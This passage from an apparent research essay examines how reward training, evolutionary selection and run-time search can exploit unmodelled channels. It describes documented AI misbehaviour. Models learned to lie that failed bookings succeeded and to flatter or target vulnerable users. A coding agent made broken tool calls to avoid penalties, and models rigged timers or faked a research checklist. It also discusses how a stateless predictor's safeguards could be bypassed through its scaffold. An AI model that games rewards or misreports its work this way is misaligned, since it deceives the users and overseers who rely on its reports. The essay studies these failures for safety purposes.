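Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action. They set it to ignore all future rewards, yet in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it cooperated mostly in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. The same could happen with slow heat. If a learner tends to repeat its choices, most hours of heavy computation follow other such hours, so heavy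 computation appears to lower the error immediately.

Some researchers train robots without episodes. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged robot that learns to walk in about an hour from its own physical experience. It is rewarded for progress in the required direction and learns continuously, without returning to a starting position. Lupu and colleagues mention overheating as an effect that is hard to simulate. A gait that keeps the motors cool could earn more reward later, and no episode boundary would cut off that benefit. Training could therefore find a thermal channel, though the heat would come from the robot's motors and not from its computation, and the walking results are not evidence that the robot used one.

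### Training on users' reactions

The clearest evidence that training on reward reinforces outputs for their effects in the world comes from language models trained on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. They used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. After each round of conversations, they raised the probability of responses with especially good ratings and lowered it for those with especially bad ones. Like the score-function estimator, their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, samples responses and makes them more or less likely depending on how users react.

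The model had been safety-trained and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The advice setting had a longer causal path. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the answer, and then returned to the conversation. Williams and colleagues arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the action. Training did not differentiate through the user's decision, but it could still reinforce answers that influenced the decision, because the decision affected a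 rating before the conversation ended.

The effect also did not have to work on most people. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Giving everyone harmful answers would have lost reward from the other 98 percent, but adapting the answers to each user got good ratings from both groups.

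Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the false booking claims, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change.

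These results depend on simulated users whose weaknesses Williams and colleagues wrote in, and the team ran no trials with real people. The simulated conversations lasted one or two turns. The team also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow effects on users.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert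 testers felt the model was slightly off, but offline tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. It began rolling the update back three days after completing the release.

OpenAI did not isolate the ratings' effect, and it also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible factors. The case involved real people, but it is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the simulated experiment.

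OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that people come to regret. But like a longer episode, it also lets training reinforce outputs for their slower effects, including changes in what users want.

### Updating models from live use

Developers of coding tools have since shortened the time between a user's reaction and the next update to a few hours. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next action and offers it as a suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers train it with the score-function formula. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing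 nothing 0. If a programmer accepts with probability a, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

Tab is a predictor trained on reactions to its own predictions, and its reward does not distinguish between anticipating a programmer and influencing one. Suppose a suggestion matches what the programmer would have typed 20 percent of the time, and another 10 percent of the time the programmer accepts it only because Tab showed it. Showing it earns 0.05 on average, so training encourages it. If the programmer accepted it only when it matched what they would have typed, showing it would earn −0.05 on average and training would discourage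 it.

Jain explains that the formula works only on actions sampled from the model being updated, so the developers have to release each new version to get data for the next step. Each release and round of data collection took them 1.5 to 2 hours. In the machine room example, if p is now 0.9 but the model collected its data earlier, when p was 0.5, the uncorrected formula gives about −19.4 instead of −3.

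If the log records the old probabilities, engineers can correct for them and recover −3 without deploying anything. So a log of past choices and their outcomes can give a channel credit even if the log was complete before training began. Training on an archive of rewarded actions lacks the protection that an archive of temperatures gives in offline supervised training.

By March 2026, Cursor was also updating Composer, its coding agent, from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, users kept 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for an open-source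 training framework, with users' acceptances and rejections as the reward.

Composer also learned to exploit its developers' practice of discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the agent began making broken calls, which never received a negative reward. Discarded examples cause no update, but training on the remaining failures makes genuine attempts less likely, which shifts probability to other actions, including broken calls. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting such calls as negative examples. In another case, the agent put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

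Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is reasonable for broken tool calls, but less so for flattery, which users may like. It wouldn't apply to heat in the machine room, where the forecast looks the same either way.

In all these cases, the models exerted influence through visible output (advice, suggestions, questions and tool calls). The cases show how reward gives credit to effects that nobody differentiated through, but none involves a predictor using heat or another side effect of its own computation. The broken tool calls come somewhat closer, because the developers had not accounted for how those calls affected the training signal.

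### Exploiting the timer

The closest documented case of a reward-trained model using an unmodelled computational channel involves timing. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write fast programs for graphics processors. It first taught the model to write programs that ran correctly, then rewarded it for each program's measured speed. Training produced programs that distorted the timing measurement, giving a recorded speed-up of 18-fold although the computation was no faster.

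This case meets all four requirements of the feedback condition. The model wrote different programs, some of them changed the timer's reading, the reading set the reward, and training made highly rewarded programs more likely. The designers had assumed that a program could improve its time only by running faster. Li and colleagues say that such exploits often take careful human inspection to detect.

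This case differs from the machine room in two ways. The channel ran through the execution of a program the model had written, which an engineer could read, rather than through the computation that produced the program. Li and colleagues also put earlier programs and their scores into the model's prompt, so the model could build on a successful exploit without a change to its weights. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the exploit came from weight updates.

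Agents also use similar exploits when they work on such tasks for a benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent). The most common exploit, found in 6.4 percent of all submissions, was computing at a lower precision than the task required. Two kinds of interference with the timing accounted for 3.3 and 2.5 percent. These figures show that agents can find the timing channel, but they do not establish that agents learned to do so from training on this benchmark's reward.

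*Kevin* (2025) helps explain how a rare exploit can become common during training. In early experiments, most of a small model's attempts to write these programs failed. Some responses called the reference solution, and they were probably the only ones to earn a positive reward. The training method strengthened the effect by subtracting the average reward across attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in sixteen earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of about 3.9. If half succeed, each successful attempt gets a weight of 1.

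A more capable starting model reduced the problem but still sometimes optimised only the easy parts of a program. The developers stopped this by adding stricter checks that gave such answers no reward. A rarely tried shortcut could also dominate training in the machine room, where the forecast is already correct and ordinary improvement can't increase the reward.

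## Evolutionary search and choosing between models

Unlike the score-function estimator, evolutionary search doesn't need a model's probabilities for its choices. It scores a set of models, copies the ones that did well, changes the copies at random and repeats the process. Anything that raises a model's score raises the number of copies made of it, so the search selects for every way of getting a good score, including ways the designers never considered.

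A stop-gradient cannot prevent this, because evolutionary search doesn't follow a gradient. In the first bank example, training with a stop-gradient never favours a forecast for its effect on depositors. But suppose a newspaper chain runs forecasters in four similar towns, which always publish 10, 60, 90 and 100 percent respectively, and keeps the one with the highest average score. The forecaster that publishes 100 percent has the highest expected score, so the chain will tend to keep the one that nearly always causes a run. A cut in the score would still work, for instance if the scores came from a simulation in which nobody reads the forecasts.

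### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on population genetics, published an identity in 1970 that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. To apply it to the machine room, let kᵢ be the amount of computation that model i does, wᵢ the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and Δkᵢ the average difference in k between those copies and the model itself. The mean of k in the next round is the sum of wᵢ(kᵢ + Δkᵢ) divided by the sum of the wᵢ. Subtracting the old mean gives:

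change in mean k = Cov(w, k)/w̄ + average(w Δk)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of imperfect copying, such as mutation or further training between rounds.

If any requirement of the feedback condition fails, the covariance is zero on average, so there is no selection for using the channel. This happens if every model has the same k, or if engineers copy models without regard to their scores. It also happens if k doesn't affect the scores, either because all the models give off the same heat or because the thermometer is across town.

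A positive covariance is weaker evidence. The equation describes whatever happened in a particular round, so k can rise by luck or because models with a high k happen to be better in some other way. To attribute the covariance to the channel, we again need a comparison with the channel blocked.

Now let two models that always forecast 20 degrees compete in separate, identical rooms, one at k = 1 and the other at k = 0. Their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the readings are normally distributed, the probability that the model at k = 1 has the smaller squared error after one reading is:

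(2/π) arctan 2 ≈ 70 percent

Each model's average squared error over ten readings can be divided by its expected value. The ratio of the two results follows an F distribution with 10 and 10 degrees of freedom. The model at k = 1 wins if this ratio is below 4, which happens about 98 percent of the time. If the winner leaves two copies and the loser none, the mean of k rises on average from 0.5 to 0.70 when the models are compared after one reading each, or to 0.98 after ten.

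Smaller differences take longer to detect. A model at k = 0.6 beats one at k = 0.4 only 54 percent of the time after one reading and 64 percent after ten. It would need about 290 readings, or twelve days, to win 98 percent of the time.

Training between rounds of selection can reverse the effect of selection if there are enough updates per round. Suppose half the models have k = 0.4 and half have k = 0.6, and engineers pair each model with one from the other half. In each round, they compare the paired models' squared errors over ten readings and replace the loser with a copy of the winner. On average, this raises the mean of k by 0.029. Between rounds, gradient descent trains the models on a loss that includes the electricity charge, and each update lowers k by 0.001. The mean still rises by about 0.019 with ten updates per round, but falls by about 0.021 with fifty.

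### Circuits that used their surroundings

Hardware experiments from the 1990s and early 2000s provide physical evidence that selection can find undeclared channels. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and let the search use 100 cells in one corner. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, far faster than the tones' periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, and the circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones.

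A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of the cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip for about five seconds, and scored it by the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutated and recombined offspring filled the other 49 places. Better strings produced more offspring. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it without visible errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

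Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which cells mattered. The working part of the circuit had only 32 cells. Some of these had no path of wires to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The search had found a circuit that depended on a route missing from the chip's wiring diagram, without being given any information about such routes.

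The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range of the search but made errors at higher or lower temperatures. When Thompson moved the best string to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another string from the final population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

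*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. The parts were ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

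Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds in which the equipment sampled the output. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial. When someone held a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. In other experiments, a circuit worked only while the oscilloscope measuring it was plugged in, because the circuit used the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

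The radio used a channel into the circuit and didn't change what the computers transmitted. The experiment therefore shows that selection doesn't depend on whether the designers declared an input, but it isn't an example of a circuit influencing the outcomes around it. Selection would also act on an outward channel, such as the machine room's heat, if its effects reached the score, but that conclusion relies on the Price equation, not on the experiment.

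Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to specify in advance which signals can affect a simulated circuit. Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) treat this as a limitation of simulation in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, since they want machines that develop their own sensors. Designers who want to exclude side channels can use the same limitation as a safeguard. However, a simulation of the evolved oscillators that included the expected stray capacitance failed to oscillate, so a search confined to that simulation would have rejected designs that worked.

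To keep circuits from relying too heavily on their surroundings, Thompson also proposed testing each one on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A configuration that exploited the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others. But varying the conditions would not help with a side channel that works in all of them. For example, if heavy computation steadied the temperature in ten different machine rooms, testing each model in every room would only measure the benefit of the heat more precisely.

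### Adding an outer loop to a predictor

An outer loop is a slower process that chooses among the models, checkpoints or settings that an inner training process produces. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding one would make learners act on incentives they previously ignored. Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their score on the last step, replaces the bottom 20 percent with copies of learners from the top 20 percent, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss or reward stays the same throughout.

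The copying step is a form of evolutionary selection, and in the machine room it would work quickly. Suppose a large population, half at k = 0 and half at k = 1, is ranked by a single squared error. About 86 percent of the worst fifth then run at k = 0, and about 66 percent of the best fifth run at k = 1. Replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth once raises the share at k = 1 from 50 to about 60 percent.

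The supervised test was the problem with two random numbers, in which predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the other's variance at the next step. Gradient descent pulls both predictions towards zero, so a learner must repeatedly give up current accuracy to act on the incentive. Learners almost never did this with gradient descent alone, but often did with population-based training and a large population.

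The variation could come from noise in the updates, which produces candidates that the average gradient would never lead to. If each update moves a prediction a fraction a of the way towards the latest number it was meant to predict, the prediction fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of √(a/(2 − a)). It exceeds 0.5 about once in three million steps at a = 0.02, and about 16 percent of the time at a = 0.4. A learner that strays above 0.5 soon has a lower loss on the other number, and if the outer loop ranks it at that moment, it may be copied.

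The reinforcement learning test was the prisoner's dilemma against one's own previous move. Krueger and colleagues define the reward as:

reward = C(last move) − ½ C(this move) − ½

where C is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperating on this move alone costs ½, but an agent that cooperates with probability q on every move earns on average:

q − q/2 − ½ = (q − 1)/2

This rises with q. An agent's current policy is correlated with its previous move, so the last step of an interval tends to favour cooperators, even though the outer loop uses the reward for only one step.

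Agents trained with population-based training often cooperated, and cooperated more when populations were larger and intervals were shorter. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it before the inner loop changes its behaviour. Unlike the REINFORCE outer loop described earlier, population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1.

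To explain how cooperation could persist at T = 1, Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. On the next step, the new defector earns ½ because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½. The outer loop then replaces the original defector with a copy of the new one. Krueger and colleagues say that this cycle repeats, but under their rules it ends. Both defectors now earn −½, less than the cooperators, and after a few more rounds copies of cooperators replace them both.

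The same rules also keep a population of defectors stable. A single agent that switches to cooperating earns −1 while the rest earn −½, so the outer loop replaces it immediately. In this simplified version, selection at T = 1 can preserve cooperation but cannot spread it from one agent. With T = 2, an agent that cooperates throughout the interval earns 0 on the last step, more than the defectors, so the outer loop copies it. The real experiments started from random policies and kept training the agents between rounds, so they did not depend on a lone cooperator appearing among defectors.

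### Recommending articles

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing a user an article increases that type of user's interest in the topic. It also changes how often users of that type return, depending on how much the article interests them. The recommender is a small network trained by gradient descent to predict clicks.

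The experiment used 20 learners, each on its own copy of the site, with and without population-based training, and was repeated 20 times with matching random seeds. Every ten steps, the outer loop of population-based training copied the parameters of the more accurate learners over those of the less accurate ones. It didn't adjust any settings in this experiment, so the difference between the runs with and without it came entirely from copying.

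The outer loop made the learners more accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made their interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the site. Since a better recommender might change its users more in any case, Krueger and colleagues also compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change above 60 percent accuracy and less change at low accuracy. They suggest that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

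The simulated users are programmed to change, even without an outer loop, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would respond this way. The result held only when the user types started out roughly equally common and the mix of users could change faster than their interests (at rates of 0.03 and 0.003 in the main runs). The comparison does show that choosing among learners can increase a recommender's influence on its audience while the accuracy measure and network stay the same.

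### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that leaves the outer loop in place. It trains N learners in N copies of an environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. At time t, learner i works in environment (i + t) mod N. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to an environment between two rounds of selection. A learner that makes its environment easier to predict therefore passes the benefit to the next learner there.

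In the prisoner's dilemma, let q be an agent's probability of cooperating and q′ that of the agent that has just left its environment. The average reward becomes:

q′ − q/2 − ½

If q′ is unrelated to q, cooperating only lowers an agent's reward, and selection favours defection. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level found without an outer loop. The exception was a population of ten with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

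Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception, but the rotation may contribute to it. Under their formula, learner i always follows learner i + 1. If the outer loop has made those two learners copies of each other, then q′ = q and the reward is again (q − 1)/2, which rises with cooperation. Such neighbours could affect the average more in a small population that changes at every step. One could test this by randomly reshuffling the rotation order.

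Context swapping also worked on Q-learning, which had sometimes learned to cooperate without an outer loop. In the full set of 30 runs, ten agents learned to cooperate most of the time, a smaller share than in the five runs described earlier. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. With both the special start and context swapping, none learned to cooperate most of the time.

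Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and had no significant effect on the drift when there was one. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so a learner moving between them faces a different task each time.

Whether rotation helps also depends on when the benefit arrives. If a model's heat takes an hour to affect the machine room, moving each model to another room every hour would pass its benefit to the next model. In the original machine room, a model's heat affects the reading that scores its own forecast, so rotation doesn't help because the model benefits before it moves.

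### What each kind of search needs

Selection provides much less information per test than backpropagation, which calculates a derivative for every parameter from a single example. Choosing the best of 1,024 models provides at most ten bits, however many parameters the models have. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) describe the large number of trials as the main drawback of an evolutionary approach in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. The need for so many trials protects against side channels to some extent, because an engineer who can run only a few live comparisons will miss the effects of weak ones.

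Evolution strategies can lower the cost. These methods randomly change all the parameters of a model at once, test the changed versions, and move the original towards the changes that scored well. In a common version, each random change comes with its exact opposite, and the difference between the two scores determines the update. Suppose the score responds linearly to small changes and there is no other noise. Let g be the slope of the score with respect to k, and G the sum of the squared slopes for all parameters, including k. The number of pairs needed for the estimate of g to be three standard errors from zero is:

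9(G + g²)/g²

If only k affects the score, this comes to 18 pairs, even if the network has a billion other parameters. If 99 other parameters have slopes of the same size, it comes to 909 pairs. Changing one parameter at a time instead takes two deployments for every parameter, including those that don't affect the score.

As ordinary training finishes, the slopes for the parameters that control forecasting accuracy shrink towards zero. This shrinks G and makes any remaining side channel easier to detect. Real readings add noise, so the machine room would need more tests than this formula gives. But having too many parameters to test one by one does not make a large network safe from this kind of search.

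Selection can also work without a slope. Suppose the cooling unit runs steadily only when k is at least 0.8, so the variance is 1 above that point and 4 below it. At k = 0.5, even the total derivative is zero, and comparing k = 0.4 with k = 0.6 would show no difference. An evolutionary search whose mutations have a standard deviation of 0.3 would put about 16 percent of the copies above 0.8. Out of 50 copies, about eight would run the room steadily, and selection could favour them.

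A search can still fail if partial success earns nothing. Thompson's earlier attempts, which counted only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, failed. The oscillator search also needed to reward circuits that merely produced a strong signal. So an undeclared channel is easier to find when even slight use of it helps, as with k in the original machine room, or when one mutation is enough to use it fully.

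Thompson and colleagues point out that some mutations have no effect at first but make a later improvement possible. In their smallest example, a string of two bits scores 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single change to the string 00 improves the score. But a mutation to 01 doesn't lower the score, so it may survive by chance, and one more mutation then produces 11. A channel that requires two changes could arise in the same way, provided the first does no harm.

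Selection needs variation, but too much variation destroys what it has found. Thompson and colleagues cite a limit on the mutation rate per bit, m, for a population to keep its best string:

m = ln s / l

Here l is the length of the string, and s is the number of offspring the best string leaves divided by the average for the rest. With s = 2, the limit is about 0.7 mutations per copy. Thompson's circuit search used 2.7, which can still work if many of the bits have no effect on the circuit. Mutation would be more likely to break a side channel that depends on hundreds of exact settings than one that depends on a single amount of computation.

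Evolutionary search also differs from reinforcement learning in where the variation comes from. If a model always runs at k = 0.5, the score-function estimator used in reinforcement learning has no other choice to compare. Evolutionary search varies the model itself, so it can still produce a copy that runs at k = 0.6. Making every model deterministic therefore removes credit under reinforcement learning but not under evolutionary search.

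Gradient updates also usually grow with the slope of the loss, whereas selection by rank depends only on the order of the scores. Thompson and colleagues recommend ranking because it gives the best model the same expected number of offspring however large its lead. A side channel that improves accuracy by a tenth of a percent can therefore be favored as strongly as one that improves it by half, provided the tests are long enough to rank the models reliably.

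Some systems, such as CUDA-L1, combine the two methods. Even if CUDA-L1's weight updates had been protected, a program that distorted the timer could still have influenced later programs through the prompt.

### People as outer loops

Engineers run an outer loop whenever they choose among systems by performance. The most systematic kind is hyperparameter search, which tries out settings that the inner training process doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, the size of the network, or how long a model may compute before answering. If the search uses live readings from the machine room, it gives credit for heat through any setting that affects k.

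Krueger and colleagues note that population-based training has more control than most such searches because it copies parameters as well as settings. Other methods affect parameters only indirectly, such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to decide which settings to try next. In the machine room, gradient descent leaves k unchanged at any learning rate, so a search over learning rates alone would not reward heat. A search over network sizes would, because larger networks do more computation.

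Suppose a team tests 20 network sizes for a day each and keeps the one with the lowest error. The larger networks steady the room, so one of them will probably win. If the sizes also differ in forecasting skill, the team cannot tell from the live errors how much of the improvement came from better forecasts. Scoring all 20 on archived readings would separate forecasting skill from the effect on the room.

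Companies also choose between versions of a product with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to one version or the other and compare the results. What they assign determines which channels count in the comparison. If they assign individual users, the benefit a version gets from changing its users' habits stays within its own group and counts in its favour. If both versions affect a server or room that the groups share, the effect may reach both groups and cancel out. Assigning whole buildings or data centres would make those effects count again.

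The length of the test plays the same role as the length of an episode. A one-week test rewards whatever raises the score within a week, while a longer test can also reward slower effects on users. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was this kind of selection loop.

A/B tests and tournaments also reward a version for harming its rival. Suppose two forecasting models share a processor, and one uses so much memory that the other often fails to answer in time. The first model wins the comparison even though its forecasts are no better than before. In the Price equation, the number of copies depends on relative scores, so a model can leave more copies by improving its own score or by lowering the others'. Selection could therefore favor a channel that only damages competitors as much as one that makes outcomes more predictable, like the heat channel in the machine room.

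Developers' informal choices are weaker outer loops. A team that chooses between two versions every month provides at most 12 bits of information a year. That could be enough to raise a single setting such as k over time, but it is far too little to assemble a complicated exploit from random changes. But if the inner training process already produces some models that contain the exploit, one choice may be enough to keep it.

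A team that has to compare two models on live outcomes can remove some of this credit by running them in the same room at the same time, so that both forecast the same readings. Using separate computers would also keep one model from slowing the other down. The room would still be steadier than without them, but the comparison would no longer favour the model that steadied it.

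## Search at run time

A model can also find a side channel after training, through run-time search. This means the model tries options and reacts to the results while it works, with no change to its weights.

Suppose the designers of the machine room train a language model on archived data, freeze its weights and give it a tool for running programs. They prompt it to keep its squared error as low as possible. Every hour it receives the latest reading, its own past errors and a list of the programs it has run. One night it runs a long calculation to improve its forecast. The forecast stays at 20 degrees, but the average squared error drops from 4 to 1 and rises again when the calculation ends. The model repeats the calculation, and the error again drops and then rises. It then starts the calculation once more and leaves it running.

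Training never rewarded this, so the case doesn't contradict the feedback condition, which is a claim about what training optimises. But the four requirements carry over. Observations in the model's context, which is the text it can read while working, take the place of the training signal. The model's own reasoning takes the place of the update rule:

1. Variation: the model tries options that use the channel differently.
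2. Effect: these options change something in the world.
3. Return: the change alters something the model later observes.
4. Credit: the model's reasoning makes it more likely to repeat an option that a better result followed.

Search also needs an objective, because at run time no loss function defines what counts as better. The objective can come from the prompt or from training, either because training rewarded it or because of biases in the learning process.

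### Credit without an update

Language models can assign credit without an update rule, although credit is the only one of the four that seems to need one. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and Wang (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and their scores. As this record grew, the model's answers improved on number puzzles, creative writing, simulated science tasks and competition mathematics.

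*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) uses the term "verbal credit assignment" for a version with more detailed feedback. The model proposes a rule for solving a visual puzzle, a program tests the rule on worked examples, and the model receives feedback on where the result differs from the right answer. If the rule fails badly, a coordinating model can add variation by starting new agents to look for other patterns.

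How much evidence would the model in the machine room need? An ideal reasoner would compare two explanations of the readings it gets during heavy computation, one with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 4. If the room really is steadier, each reading adds to the logarithm of the odds, on average:

ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 ≈ 0.318

A reasoner that initially gives the idea a one in ten chance needs about 14 readings to become 90 percent confident, and one that starts at one in a thousand needs about 29. Language models don't do this calculation exactly, but it shows that a day or so of readings could be enough. Knowledge from training matters more for deciding what to try. A model trained on text about cooling units might test a constant load early, whereas random mutation would be no more likely to try that than anything else.

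A model with a long context can also link events that fell in separate episodes during training. If heat takes an hour to affect the room, reinforcement learning with one-hour episodes does not reward heavy computation for the later benefit. But a model that can read a whole day's log can connect the heavy computation at two o'clock with the steady reading at three.

### Three set-ups

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a standard language model, the number of operations in a pass depends mainly on the length of the input, so the model has almost no way to vary k. Even if it could, the pass would be over before the thermometer took its reading. If the model has no memory, the next pass starts with no record of what happened, so the model can't use the reading to adjust k.

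Long reasoning without tools removes the first obstacle, because a model that writes before it answers can vary k by writing more or fewer words. Return still fails, because the model receives no readings while it writes. But the model could recall that cooling units run more evenly under a constant load, conclude that a long answer would steady the room, and write one. It would then be using the channel based on an inference. If this cooling unit ran less evenly under load, nothing in the model's context would correct the mistake.

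Some systems add a second model, a judge, that scores each draft and sends it back for revision. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which the judge's scores kept rising while the true quality of the drafts fell. This kind of loop can find weaknesses in the judge, but it can discover the effect of heat only if the judge's score depends on the room.

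An agent with tools and observations can meet all four requirements, as in the overnight calculation example. Return still depends on what enters the agent's context. If the context contains only readings from a thermometer across town, heavy computation doesn't visibly change them. Designers could also leave the agent's errors and the room's readings out of its context, though a forecaster may need recent readings to do its job.

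### What statelessness prevents

Bengio and colleagues ban writable memory between queries as part of a broader requirement that their predictor be stateless, meaning its answer may depend only on the current query. They present this as an additional protection against strategies that need such memory.

In the machine room, the predictor cannot conduct the search on its own because it is stateless. It might compute heavily for one query and lightly for the next, but it would have no record of the two results to compare.

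However, the query can serve as the memory. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffold" to mean the code that calls the predictor and determines what to release. If the scaffold copies yesterday's errors and workloads into each query, a stateless predictor can compare them. The scaffold can also search by querying the predictor for the expected error at different values of k and choosing the best one, as the designers could do between releases. The predictor would only answer queries, but the system would find the channel and use it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be agentic even if its predictor isn't. Their rule that the scaffold's criteria must be explicit and open to audit might not help, because "choose the setting with the lowest expected error" is explicit, and an auditor could easily approve it without thinking of the cooling unit.

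Statelessness also permits long reasoning within a query. A component called the Explainer generates sets of statements that might bear on the question, and the predictor estimates how likely the statements are and averages over several sets. This is close to long reasoning without tools, since the predictor receives no new observations before it answers. It takes more computation than a direct answer, so it gives off more heat.

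A fixed habit doesn't need memory either, since a predictor that always computes heavily will keep the room steady. Its answers to different queries can also fit together as parts of one plan, because the same weights produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues respond to that possibility mainly by arguing that predictors with the necessary pattern of coordinated errors are rare and that nothing in training favors them.

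The hardware also retains traces of earlier work. A chip may still be warm from the last query when the next one arrives. Statelessness, as Bengio and colleagues define it, allows this as long as the warmth doesn't change the predictor's answer. If it did, for example by affecting the timing of operations, the answer would no longer depend on the query alone. The definition therefore restricts channels into the predictor but not channels out of it.

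### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed weights does this by reacting to feedback in its context. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) examined it in two set-ups, which *LCO* (2026) reuses to test a remedy. In output refinement, an agent rewrites a tweet over several rounds to attract more engagement, and the tweet may become more toxic. In policy refinement, an agent pursues a goal with tools in a simulated environment, and the feedback can change its actions as well as its wording.

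*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) showed that feedback can lead a model to an exploit it doesn't find in separate attempts. OpenAI models were given a task in which they could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make it look as though they had done research that they hadn't. After a failed attempt, the model received its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again with its earlier attempts still in context. The small model gpt-4o-mini never found the exploit in 10,000 separate attempts, but found it in 2 percent of the runs with reflection. The highest rate among the larger models was 97 percent.

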